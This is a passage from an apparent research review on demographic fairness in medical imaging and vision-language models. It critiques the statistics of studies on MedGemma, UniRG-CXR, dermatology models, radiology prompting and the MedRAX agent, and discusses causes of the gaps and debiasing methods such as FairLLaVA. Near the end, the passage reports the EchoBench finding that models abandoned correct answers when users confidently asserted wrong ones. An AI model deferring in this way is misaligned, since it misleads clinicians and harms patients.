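MedGemma 4B had a RadGraph F1 of 10.5 on MIMIC-CXR in this study, while Google reported 21.9 for the instruction-tuned version. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained 17.9 for MedGemma in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* when they also supplied the patient's previous X-ray and report, if available.

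Differences in the reference reports probably explain much of this. Bhosale and colleagues used a version of MIMIC-CXR from the LLaVA-Rad project, in which GPT-4 had reorganised the original reports into sections. They scored the findings section, whereas Google scored the findings and impression together. For PadChest, Bhosale and colleagues used reports that ChatGPT had translated from Spanish, with the findings extracted by another language model. LLaVA-Rad, unlike MedGemma, had learned to write reports in the same form as the MIMIC-CXR references.

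Writing style seems to explain part of the gap between MedGemma 4B and LLaVA-Rad on MIMIC-CXR, because the gap is smallest on GREEN, the measure that depends least on wording. MedGemma's score was 10% of LLaVA-Rad's on BLEU-4, 35% on RadGraph F1 and 56% on GREEN. Since MedGemma still trails on GREEN, style is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The prompt and the choice of patients may also have affected the scores. Google optimised its prompts for MedGemma by hand. Bhosale and colleagues excluded patients whose race, age or sex was not recorded, and records that referred to an earlier visit, so their test set probably contains a different mix of patients from Google's.

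Scores this low can't differ much between groups, so MedGemma's small gaps are weak evidence that it detects disease equally well in all of them.

### Twelve comparisons of UniRG-CXR

Liu and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, reached a more favourable conclusion about their own model, UniRG-CXR, which they built by training the general model Qwen3-VL 8B on more than 560,000 chest X-ray studies. They compared its reports for men and women, patients under 60 and older patients, and White and non-white patients. They made some comparisons across the whole test set and others within one group, such as White patients or women. None of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and the team describes the model as "robust and fair across demographic subgroups".

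UniRG-CXR's test set was the 200 studies in the CheXpert Plus test collection. The score, 1/RadCliQ, combines four measures of similarity to the radiologist's report, and higher is better. The model scored 1.01 for women and 1.02 for men. The largest gap was between White women (1.13) and non-white women (0.92), a difference of 0.22 before rounding.

That result gives a rough estimate of the gap this sample could detect. Because the difference of 0.22 was not significant, its standard error must be at least 0.22 / 1.96, or about 0.11. If the 200 studies divide evenly by sex and race, comparing all men with all women doubles the number of studies in each group and reduces the standard error to about 0.08 at best. The observed sex gap would then have to exceed about 0.16 to be significant. The true gap would have to be about 0.22, or a fifth of the average score, to have an 80% chance of being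 detected.

On a private collection of 11,815 studies, UniRG-CXR beat MedGemma by 0.19, which the team presents as a clear improvement. UniRG-CXR's reports could be worse for non-white women than for White women by more than this lead, and this study could easily have missed the difference.

The team also had to use broad groups because the sample was small. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert, so only about ten of the 200 studies would be theirs. Liu and colleagues also tested the model on 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies. Comparing patient groups there could have cut the standard errors to about a third, or somewhat less sharply if many patients had no recorded race.

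In a separate evaluation, four radiologists counted the clinically significant findings that each model left out. MedGemma omitted an average of 1.28 per report, GPT-5 0.98 and UniRG-CXR 0.88. Counts like these, broken down by patient group, would test fairness more directly than measuring similarity to another text.

### Accuracy by skin tone

Dermatology studies usually group patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I (very light skin that always burns) to VI (very dark skin). In *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested MedGemma 1.5 on 3,333 photographs of the ten most common disease categories in Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection.

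MedGemma 1.5 correctly diagnosed 30.9% of patients with type V skin and 28.1% of those with type VI, its worst group. GPT-4o mini scored 30.6% and 26.0% on the same two types. SkinGPT-R1, the team's own model, scored about 55% on both and did worst on type I, the lightest skin, at 41.4%. The team therefore did not find dark skin consistently harder to diagnose from these photographs.

MedGemma's result for type VI is imprecise. If this skin type is as rare in the test as in the full collection, where it makes up about 4%, the result rests on roughly 130 photographs and is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The developers of a competing model ran the test, and MedGemma is sensitive to how it is prompted. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives a much higher figure of 73.5%, but that comes from Google's four-option skin test.

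Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) is a harder collection, with 656 photographs of skin conditions confirmed by biopsy. LLaVA-Med was right for 1.4% of patients with type V or VI skin, or about 3 of some 200 photographs. SkinGPT-R1's accuracy for its worst group was 7.1%, which Shen and colleagues describe as a five-fold improvement but which is still far too low for diagnosis.

*DermoGPT* (2026) turns DDI into multiple-choice questions and divides the lowest accuracy of any skin-type group by the highest. A model whose lowest and highest accuracies are 60% and 80% scores 0.75, while one with 20% accuracy in every group gets the best possible score of 1. The ratio therefore does not reward high overall performance, although the paper states that it does. The paper avoids this problem in practice by also reporting each group's accuracy.

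Other studies test the diagnosis of melanoma, where errors are more dangerous. Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, tested the model on 324 images with biopsy results. Its sensitivity, specificity (the share of patients without melanoma whom it correctly cleared) and accuracy were significantly lower for skin types III to VI than for types I and II. A shifted threshold cannot fully explain the gap, because both sensitivity and specificity were lower. ChatGPT-4o dates from May 2024, and *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* argues that such results do not describe newer models. It also points out that HAM10000 and similar collections contain mostly light-skinned patients and lack standard labels for skin tone.

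Data from other countries can widen the range of patients but make comparisons harder. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tests MedGemma 4B on datasets including eSkinHealth, a collection of photographs of neglected tropical diseases in West African patients. A low score on this collection could come from darker skin, unfamiliar diseases or different cameras. To separate these causes, researchers need photographs of the same diseases on different skin types.

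### When the prompt states race, sex or skin type

Generative models also accept a description of the patient, which can affect the answer even if the image stays the same. Researchers can test this by changing only the description. The disease and image quality are then the same in both versions, so they cannot explain a consistent difference in the answers.

In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) used the DDI photographs to test whether stating the patient's skin type in the prompt improves diagnosis. They gave each image to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with no skin type, with the correct one and with each of two incorrect ones, for 5,248 evaluations in all. None of the labels significantly improved accuracy. The choice of model mattered much more, since Gemini's odds of a more accurate answer were 2.3 times as high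 as ChatGPT's.

Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, tested models on 78 sets of photographs taken by patients. They measured how often a model's list of diagnoses included one from either of two dermatologists. Adding patient details raised this share from 56.8% to 64.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered it from 68.4% to 64.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. A third dermatologist reached 74.4%. The details included skin type, age, sex, symptoms and how long the problem had lasted, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of skin type. Only about 18 of the patients reported type V or VI skin, too few for a useful comparison between groups.

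The largest of these experiments, in radiology, is reported in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026). The team took 286 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology* and rewrote the first words of each case history to give the patient one of eight combinations of race and sex, such as Asian man, Black woman or White man. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received every version both with the images and with a written description of the findings instead. The team tried three prompts and ran every combination three times, which produced 123,552 answers.

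With images, GPT-5 was right 48 to 51% of the time, Claude 24 to 27% and Gemini 25 to 29%, depending on the prompt and the stated race and sex. The written descriptions raised GPT-5's accuracy to about 81%, which suggests that reading the images was the hardest part.

The team found 14 statistically significant differences, 10 by race and 4 by sex, and concluded that the models "exhibited racial and sex biases". But it ran 288 tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 14 significant results. The table breaks down the results by prompt, and its last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

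| Prompt | Tests | Significant differences | Expected by chance | Average gap between best and worst racial group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96 | 10 | 4.8 | 1.9 points |
| Self-consistency (repeat ten times and reconcile the answers) | 96 | 4 | 4.8 | 1.6 points |
| Chain of thought (reason step by step) | 96 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.5 points |
| All | 288 | 14 | 14.4 | 1.7 points |

The P values also look consistent with chance. If there were no real differences, about three of the 288 tests would be expected to give a P value below 0.01, but the smallest in the study was about 0.02. Gemini had the largest racial gap, on images of patients described as women. It was right 28.9% of the time for Hispanic patients and 25.4% for White patients, a difference of about 30 answers out of 858.

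Horiuchi and colleagues stress that Black patients were the group with the lower score in four of the ten racial differences. Two of these four come from a single low score, GPT-5's 48.4% for Black women, which the team compared with the scores for both White and Hispanic women. Four out of ten is not unusual when any of four groups could have the lower score in each difference.

They also suggest that chain-of-thought prompting may reduce bias, because no difference was significant with that prompt. But the average racial gap fell only from 1.9 to 1.5 points, and the team did not test whether the size of the gaps differed between prompts. Because the tests overlap, significant results tend to cluster, so one prompt can have ten while another has none.

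The study is more useful as evidence against large effects. For most comparisons, its intervals rule out a change in accuracy of more than about five points. This result may not hold for new patients, because the cases had been public for years and a model that has memorized the published answer will give it however the patient is described. Newer models have also replaced the three that were tested.

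Accuracy may be too narrow a measure in any case, because a study that scores only the diagnosis can't detect bias in decisions about urgency and treatment, which involve more judgement than naming a disease. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit in which changing a patient's gender changed the urgency that five text-based models assigned in 9.9 to 43.8% of emergency cases. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to identical prompts.

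### Agents that call other tools

A generative model can also control other programs. MedRAX, an agent for chest X-rays, uses a language model to select which tool to call. After each result, the model either calls another tool or answers. The tools can classify diseases, answer questions about an image, write a report, outline organs, display images and locate a finding from a written description.

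Xu, Jin and Li (*DUCX*, 2026) looked for differences between men and women and between patients under 60 and older patients. They tested five drivers, including Gemini 3 Flash, on two sets of six-option questions. The first set has 2,500 questions from 675 published cases. The team made the second from 400 MIMIC-CXR studies, with equal numbers by sex and age, and used a language model to write its 2,000 questions.

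Most accuracy gaps were between 2 and 4 points, which the paper treats as evidence of persistent unfairness. But its figures appear to be averages of the absolute gap over 1,000 random resamples, which would be above zero even for two groups with identical results. With 1,000 questions per group and an accuracy of 50%, such groups would show a gap of about 1.8 points. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, the reported sex gap was 1.9 points for the driver Qwen3 and 2.0 for Gemini.

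The paper also reports a gap in equalised odds of up to 20.8 points, found between age groups with Qwen3-VL as the driver. It defines an answer by the number of the chosen option, so this figure seems to compare how often the agent picks, say, option C in each group. The figure is hard to interpret because an option's position has no medical meaning.

Xu and colleagues then looked for bias in the agent's use of tools before it answered. For each tool, they compared accuracy between groups on only the questions for which the agent had called that tool. The gap reached 50 points for the tool that outlines organs but stayed near zero for the disease classifier. A gap this large can easily arise when the agent rarely calls a tool. If it called the tool for four women and four men, two more correct answers for the women would create a gap of 50 points.

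For moves between tools, they calculated how often the agent goes from tool i to tool j in each group:

difference = P(next tool is j | current tool is i, group 1) − P(next tool is j | current tool is i, group 2)

If the agent uses the report writer after the classifier in 60% of cases for men and 50% for women, the difference is 10 percentage points. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, the agent returned to the classifier after displaying an image more often for men than for women. Patients with different diseases may need different tools, so a different sequence of tools is not necessarily worse.

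To study the model's reasoning, the team had another language model, DeepSeek, grade the final responses. They also counted cautious words such as "possibly" and mentions of the patient's sex or age. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, with Qwen3-VL as the driver, responses for one sex contained an average of 8.3 more cautious words than responses for the other. The interval ran from 0.4 to 34.9 words, so a few very long or repetitive responses may have produced most of the difference. For the other four drivers, the gap was at most about 0.1 words.

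These measurements can help developers decide which part of an agent to inspect, but they can't show how much of an accuracy gap is caused by tools, routes or reasoning, because they have different units and the team did not hold one stage fixed while changing another. A stronger experiment would give the driver identical tool results for patients described as men and as women, so that any consistent difference in the answers had to come from the driver.

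## Where the gaps come from

Differences in error rates between patient groups can arise at any step from choosing the patients for a dataset to choosing a decision threshold. Most of the evidence on causes comes from chest X-ray classifiers, because researchers can retrain a classifier with one thing changed with little compute.

### Who is in the data

Medical image collections get their data from few places. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of articles from 2015 to 2019 in which American imaging data came mostly from California, Massachusetts and New York, with none from 34 states. Mehda and colleagues cite an estimate that the Global South supplies less than 0.7% of the major medical datasets.

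The racial gaps in chest X-ray classification do not seem to arise because Black patients are underrepresented in the training images, although a model may well do worse on patients unlike those it was trained on. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained one classifier on CheXpert, where 7% of the training images showed Black patients, and another on MIMIC-CXR, where 18% did. They tested both classifiers on images from both hospitals and found that the gap varied with the source of the test images but not with the source of the training images. On MIMIC-CXR, each classifier labelled 25% of the diseased images of Black patients "no finding", compared with 19% of those of White patients. On CheXpert, the figures for each classifier were 23% and 20%.

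### How the images are taken

A patient who can stand usually faces the detector while the beam enters from behind (a PA view). If a patient is too ill to stand, staff often take the X-ray in bed with the beam entering from the front (an AP view), which makes the heart look larger. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) reports that in NIH ChestX-ray14, after adjustment for age and sex, the odds of consolidation were 3.3 times as high on AP images as on PA images, and the odds of pleural effusion were 1.7 times as high.

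A model can improve its score by treating the anteroposterior (AP) view as a sign of disease. Suppose it finds 90% of effusions on AP images and 70% on posteroanterior (PA) images in every patient group. If 60% of one group's effusions appear on AP images and 40% of another's do, its sensitivity will be 82% in the first group and 78% in the second.

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. But the view does not seem to explain all the differences between racial groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within each hospital, the false-positive rate differed significantly for 114 of 117 classifiers. That number fell to 102 when they also held the view fixed, and to 88 when they held the view and age band fixed. Part of that decline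 may come from the smaller groups, which make real differences harder to detect.

Tubes and hospital-specific features can mislead a model in a similar way. Most of the matching models that Sourget and colleagues tested recognised a pneumothorax better when the patient had a chest drain. If one group tends to be X-rayed before the drain is inserted and another afterwards, such a model will miss more cases in the first group. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes pneumonia and COVID-19 models that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from.

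### How reports become labels

In a 2025 conference abstract, *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues changed the labels but kept the images the same. They used 243,331 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and trained each classifier twice, once with labels that the rule-based CheXpert software had extracted from the reports and once with labels from a large language model. They measured underdiagnosis gaps using the false-positive rate for "no finding".

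| Classifier | Black–White gap, rule-based labels | Black–White gap, language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised image classifier | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| Built on Rad-DINO | 0.085 | 0.068 |
| Built on Google's CXR Foundation | 0.066 | 0.054 |

Age gaps shrank by 35 to 46%. Sex gaps, initially only 0.015 to 0.020, shrank by an average of 26%. Part of a measured gap may therefore come from errors in the reference labels. Training on bad labels can lead a model to make more mistakes in one group, or testing against them can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. The abstract does not specify which labels were used to score the test images, so the experiment cannot separate these effects.

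Labeling errors alone can create a large gap between groups, even if the labeling software is equally unreliable for everyone. Suppose the software wrongly marks 2% of healthy patients as diseased, and a perfect model then reads the X-rays. Among 1,000 young patients, of whom 800 are healthy, the software mislabels 16. The model correctly calls them healthy, but this counts as 16 missed diagnoses among the 216 patients labeled as diseased, or 7.4%. Among 1,000 old patients, of whom 300 are healthy, the same error rate produces 6 apparent misses among 706, or 0.8%. The model's apparent rate of missed diagnoses is therefore almost 7 percentage points higher for the young. This could be one reason why better labels narrowed the age gaps most.

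About three quarters of the racial gap remained with the new labels. Like the older software, the language model uses only the report, so it cannot detect disease that the radiologist missed. Glocker and colleagues point out that if radiologists miss more disease in one group, only careful relabelling of the images can repair the data.

### How disease rates differ

Racial groups in the two main American collections differ in both age and health, as Glocker and colleagues' figures show.

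| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, mean age | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | 27% | 27% | 16% |
| CheXpert, mean age | 64 | 61 | 56 |
| CheXpert, "no finding" | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | 41% | 42% | 33% |

These differences can produce unequal miss rates even if the model estimates every patient's risk correctly. By Bayes' rule,

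odds of disease after the X-ray = odds before it × strength of the evidence in the image

Suppose a faint shadow is four times as likely in a patient with an effusion as in one without. In an older age group where 40% have an effusion, seeing the shadow raises the odds of one from 0.67 to 2.67, a probability of 73%. In a younger group where 10% do, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.44, or 31%. With a threshold of 50%, the model flags the older patient but not the younger one with the same shadow.

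Age also accounts for much of the apparent effect of insurance. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, 81% of the X-rays from people with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, came from patients aged 60 or over, compared with only 28% of those from people with Medicaid. Within hospitals, the false-positive rate differed between insurance groups for 116 of 117 classifiers, but for only 18 once the team compared patients in the same age band. So the higher underdiagnosis rate that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found in Medicaid patients may partly reflect their age.

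### What training rewards and where the threshold falls

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size:

L = Σ_g (n_g / N) × L_g

Here n_g is the number of images from group g, N is the total and L_g is the group's average loss. If 78% of the images show White patients and 7% show Black patients, lowering the loss by 0.01 for White patients makes up for raising it by 0.11 for Black patients. Rare diseases are at the same disadvantage.

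If unbalanced training data is the main cause of the gaps, balancing the groups should narrow them. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some image encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from five racial categories. The median racial gap in false-positive rate was 9.6 percentage points with these encoders and 8.9 with encoders trained on the usual mix. However, the balanced set was less than a sixth as large, and the disease classifiers on top of the encoders still learned from unbalanced data. The experiment is evidence against imbalance in the encoders' training data as the main cause, but imbalance in the classifiers' training data could still contribute.

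The threshold turns a difference in scores between patient groups into a difference in error rates. Lotfinia and colleagues set each threshold to catch 80% of the positive validation images. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical classifier then caught 70% of findings in White patients and 50% in Hispanic patients, with false-positive rates of 28% and 13%, respectively. The sensitivity figures are uncertain because few young Hispanic patients had each finding, but they fit the team's general result that low false-positive rates went with low sensitivity.

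### Models can tell race from an X-ray

Radiologists generally can't identify a patient's race from an X-ray, but the models trained in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) could. They predicted self-reported race from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Yang and colleagues' probe of CheXzero's vectors, described earlier, is consistent with this result.

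The team then tested several possible explanations.

| Information available to the model | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays labelled "no finding" | 0.91–0.95 |
| X-rays without the bone-density information | 0.95–0.96 (for Black patients) |

Models could usually predict race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole, and those trained on images from a single machine or hospital location could still predict it. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the known proxies for race could not explain this ability, and that it creates an enormous risk for medical imaging models.

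Later work gives more weight to how hospitals produce the images. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) examined whether race can be predicted from the distribution of grey levels alone, without any anatomy. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), it can, and Lotter found that the X-ray view contributes substantially to race prediction. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses software to describe differences between sets of X-rays in words, also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that models predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but not race.

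### Encoded information and used information

Gaps may come from shortcuts: if a model can recognise a patient's group, the group may influence its diagnosis. One test is whether models that encode more demographic information also have larger gaps. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) compared many models in this way, and MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the models best at predicting demographics had the largest gaps. The paper's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), acknowledges that a model need not use what it encodes. A correlation can't settle whether shortcuts cause the gaps, because some third property of the models could affect both the encoding and the gaps.

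Glocker and colleagues doubt that encoding race is enough to show that a model uses it to predict disease. They explain how a model can hold information without using it. Suppose an image vector has two entries, a and b. The disease score is a + b, while a probe finds race from a − b. Patients with vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have race values of 2 and −2, but the same disease score of 4.

In their experiments, a probe predicted race about equally well (AUROC 0.77 to 0.80) from a classifier trained on all patients, one trained only on White patients and a network trained on everyday photographs. It still reached 0.67 to 0.75 from a network with random weights. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of what a model learned to use for diagnosis. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (2024) describes a similar result for breast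 images, where race was equally easy to predict whether or not the original model had been trained on patients of different races.

Glocker and colleagues also proposed testing models on resampled patients. They drew images repeatedly from the test set until the racial groups had similar sizes, ages and disease rates, and left the classifier unchanged.

| Measure | White, original → resampled | Black, original → resampled |
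|---|---|---|
| False "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 25% → 21% |
| False "no finding", CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Sensitivity for effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 84% → 85% | 79% → 80% |
| Sensitivity for effusion, CheXpert | 77% → 78% | 71% → 72% |

After resampling to match the groups on age and disease rates, the gap in false "no finding" labels almost disappeared, but the gap in sensitivity for effusion did not change. Age and disease rates therefore explain much of the first gap but little of the second. The first gap can still harm patients, because the real groups differ in age and the younger group would still have more missed diagnoses.

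A stricter test would match individual patients, for example by pairing a Black and a White patient of the same age and sex, with effusions of similar size, imaged in the same view on the same machine. If the model misses the effusion in only the Black patient in 40 of 500 pairs and in only the White patient in 20, the gap is 20/500, or 4 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 7. Bhosale and colleagues paired patients by disease labels and similar X-rays, but had no pairs from within the same group to compare against. Lotfinia and colleagues came closer to this test by comparing patients within the same hospital, view and age band, and most classifiers still showed a racial difference in false alarms.

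Researchers can also change how much demographic information a model encodes. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022), how well a model encoded age did not predict its fairness when the training data differed. Models that encoded age about equally well had an average disparity of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and 47% after training on biased data.

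In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) altered the image vectors of CheXpert patients to erase the sex, race and age information that a linear classifier can use. They then trained small neural networks on the vectors to detect disease. The underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and those aged 60 to 80 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points with the encoder of BiomedCLIP, a matching model, and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with Rad-DINO. The Black–White gap fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the interval for that change included zero. With Rad-DINO, this gap barely changed.

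This is good evidence that the classifiers had used age. AUROC also fell by 0.01 to 0.02, however, so the erasure may have removed some disease information too. Using age is not necessarily a mistake, because disease is less common in the young. The evidence that models use race is weaker. Sutariya and Petersen hid everything outside the lungs, which lowered the AUROC for predicting race on CheXpert from 0.62 to 0.57, but the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups stayed at about 0.08.

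### What combining images with text adds

Mehda and colleagues sort the biases of vision-language models by whether they enter through the training data, the alignment of images with text, or the model's use. Their paper is a narrative review, so most of its evidence comes from other studies.

A model trained mostly on English text can embed a Spanish report far from an English one with the same clinical meaning, so it may sort patients by language instead of disease.

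During alignment, training can treat a report that fits an image as a wrong match. Developers often have a language model shorten long notes beforehand, and a summary that leaves out the diagnosis makes these false mismatches harder to detect. The review argues that poor summaries are more common for minority patients, who would then be affected most. It also describes a "certainty gap", in which predictions for some groups are less stable near the decision threshold even though average results look equal.

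Lotfinia and colleagues tested one part of this account. They trained some image encoders on MIMIC-CXR reports from which they had removed 14 words for sex and race and every age written in digits. They trained others on reports with an added sentence stating the patient's race, sex and age band. The median racial gap in false-positive rate was 9.2 points without the terms and 10.2 with the added sentence. Encoders trained without any reports had significant gaps about as often as those trained with them. Explicit demographic words therefore don't seem to be a major cause of the gaps. But the final classifiers used only the image vectors, so the experiment could not detect a bias that appears when a model compares an image with a sentence.

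Mehda and colleagues conclude in their abstract that fine-tuning does not remove alignment bias. In the body of the paper, they call this a strong hypothesis, because it rests mainly on Sun and colleagues' small comparison of matching models.

The prompt can introduce bias that is not in the image. Demographic details may change how readily a model reports disease, although the experiments with stated race and skin type found no clear effect on accuracy. A user's opinion can have a much larger effect. The review cites EchoBench, a 2025 benchmark in which confident users asserted wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. LLaVA-Med did so in more than 95%, partly because it followed instructions poorly. Newer models have since replaced these. If doctors more often start with a wrong impression of patients from one group, a model that defers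 to them will make more errors in that group, even if it reads everyone's images equally well.

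## Training methods meant to narrow the gaps

Developers usually try to narrow a performance gap by changing how the model trains. They can change how much weight each patient group gets, or penalise the model for storing information about age, sex or race. Neither approach needs new images, but most methods require a record of each patient's group.

### The baselines

Resampling changes how often each group appears in training. If 900 images come from one group and 100 from another, the software can draw each image from the smaller group nine times as often. Reweighting keeps the original mix and multiplies the loss on the smaller group's images by nine. The effect on the average loss is the same, but resampling shows the model those 100 images more often, so it may memorise them. Both methods are based on the assumption that the model does badly on a group because the group is small. That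 assumption doesn't fit the results for the chest X-ray reports described earlier, where Black patients' reports almost always scored highest although White patients had more than twice as many training images.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which dates from 2019, looks at each group's loss instead of its size. It minimises the loss of the worst-off group, not the average over all patients:

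minimise max_g L_g

Suppose 90% of patients belong to group A and the rest to group B. One model has a loss of 0.3 for group A and 0.5 for group B, and another has 0.4 for both. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it favors the first model, whose average is 0.32 instead of 0.4. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, so it favors the second, where that loss is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Group DRO can make the model worse if a group's loss is high because its labels are wrong, since training then puts the most weight on fitting those errors.

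FairCLIP (2024) adds a penalty to CLIP's loss:

L = L_CLIP + λ Σ_g D(scores in the whole batch, scores in group g)

The scores measure how similar each image is to its own clinical note, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Sinkhorn distance, roughly the average amount one set of scores would have to change to match the other. If a group's scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the batch's are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the distance is about 0.1.

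Bakker and colleagues tested the official FairCLIP code and their own implementation on two datasets. The penalty reduced the Sinkhorn distances but improved neither the accuracy nor the fairness of zero-shot glaucoma diagnosis. This is probably because the penalty concerns the match between an image and its note, while diagnosis depends on whether the image is closer to "glaucoma" or "no glaucoma".

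*FairEnc* includes another test of FairCLIP, in which the model's errors may have become more even between racial groups. The equalised-odds difference fell from 13.0 to 8.5 points, although FairCLIP's figure had a spread of 5.6 points between runs. The model ranked patients less well in all three racial groups, with AUROC falling by 0.7 to 3.0 points.

### How FairLLaVA hides demographic information

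FairLLaVA, which Bhosale and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, is a training method for generative models. Its premise is that a model may use signs of a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut when it writes a report. A small classifier is trained to predict these attributes from the language model's internal vectors, called hidden states, and training changes the hidden states until the classifier can no longer do so.

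The team used BiomedCLIP's image encoder and the language model Vicuna. They froze both and trained only the layer that connects them and a set of LoRA additions to the language model. For each image, the software condenses the hidden states from a middle layer into one vector, h. The classifier φ then estimates the probability of each possible value of an attribute a, such as "female". Its own loss is the usual one for classification:

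L_DAC = −(1/B) Σᵢ log φ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

B is the number of patients in the batch. The loss falls as the classifier gets better at naming each patient's group. A second loss, which applies to the report-writing model, measures how much the classifier gains from having the right patient's vector:

L_DIM = (1/B) Σᵢ log φ(aᵢ | hᵢ) − (1 / (B(B−1))) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} log φ(aᵢ | hⱼ)

Suppose a batch holds one woman and one man, and the classifier assigns a 90% probability to each person's correct sex. It therefore assigns a 10% probability to "female" for the man's vector and to "male" for the woman's. L_DIM is log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2. If training changes the model's hidden states so that the classifier gives 50% in every case, L_DIM falls to zero.

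The full loss adds the ordinary loss for predicting the next word of the report:

L_total = λ₁ L_DAC + λ₂ L_DIM + λ₃ L_LM

At each step, the software first updates only the classifier. It then freezes the classifier and updates the connecting layer and the LoRA additions, using L_DIM and L_LM. The classifier has to keep learning because the model could otherwise lower L_DIM by making it confidently wrong. If the classifier always gave the wrong sex, reversing its answers would still reveal each patient's sex.

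On MIMIC-CXR, the team weighted age at 0.6, race at 0.2 and sex at 0.1, roughly in proportion to LLaVA-Rad's gaps for each attribute. The classifier adds only about 57,000 parameters, and one pass through the data took 17 hours on eight GPUs.

The penalty removes only the demographic information that a small classifier can find in one layer, and the frozen image encoder still supplies the same information as before. Askari and Golnari's erasure experiment suggests that removing demographic information narrows a gap only if the model was using it, and may also remove information about disease.

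### FairLLaVA on X-rays and skin images

The table compares FairLLaVA with four other models on MIMIC-CXR. The "adversarial classifier" method also penalises demographic information, but it trains its classifier before the main training starts. Higher overall scores and smaller gaps are better.

| Method | GREEN | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | RadGraph F1 | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
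| LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 | 29.8 | 6.2 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| Resampling | 34.6 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| Reweighting | 24.4 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial classifier | 9.4 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 0.3 | 10.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 28.5 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 |

FairLLaVA narrowed five of the six gaps compared with LLaVA-Rad, but its overall scores were about 1.5 points lower on GREEN and 1.3 points lower on RadGraph F1. The sixth gap, the racial gap in GREEN, narrowed only when comparing patients of the same age band and sex.

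The age gap in RadGraph F1 narrowed the most, from 20.0 to 5.6 points. Hiding age probably explains only part of this reduction, because resampling and reweighting, which hide nothing, brought the same gap down to 7.5 and 8.6 points respectively. All these models had the same language model, image encoder and number of training passes, so something in that shared setup may have caused much of the reduction.

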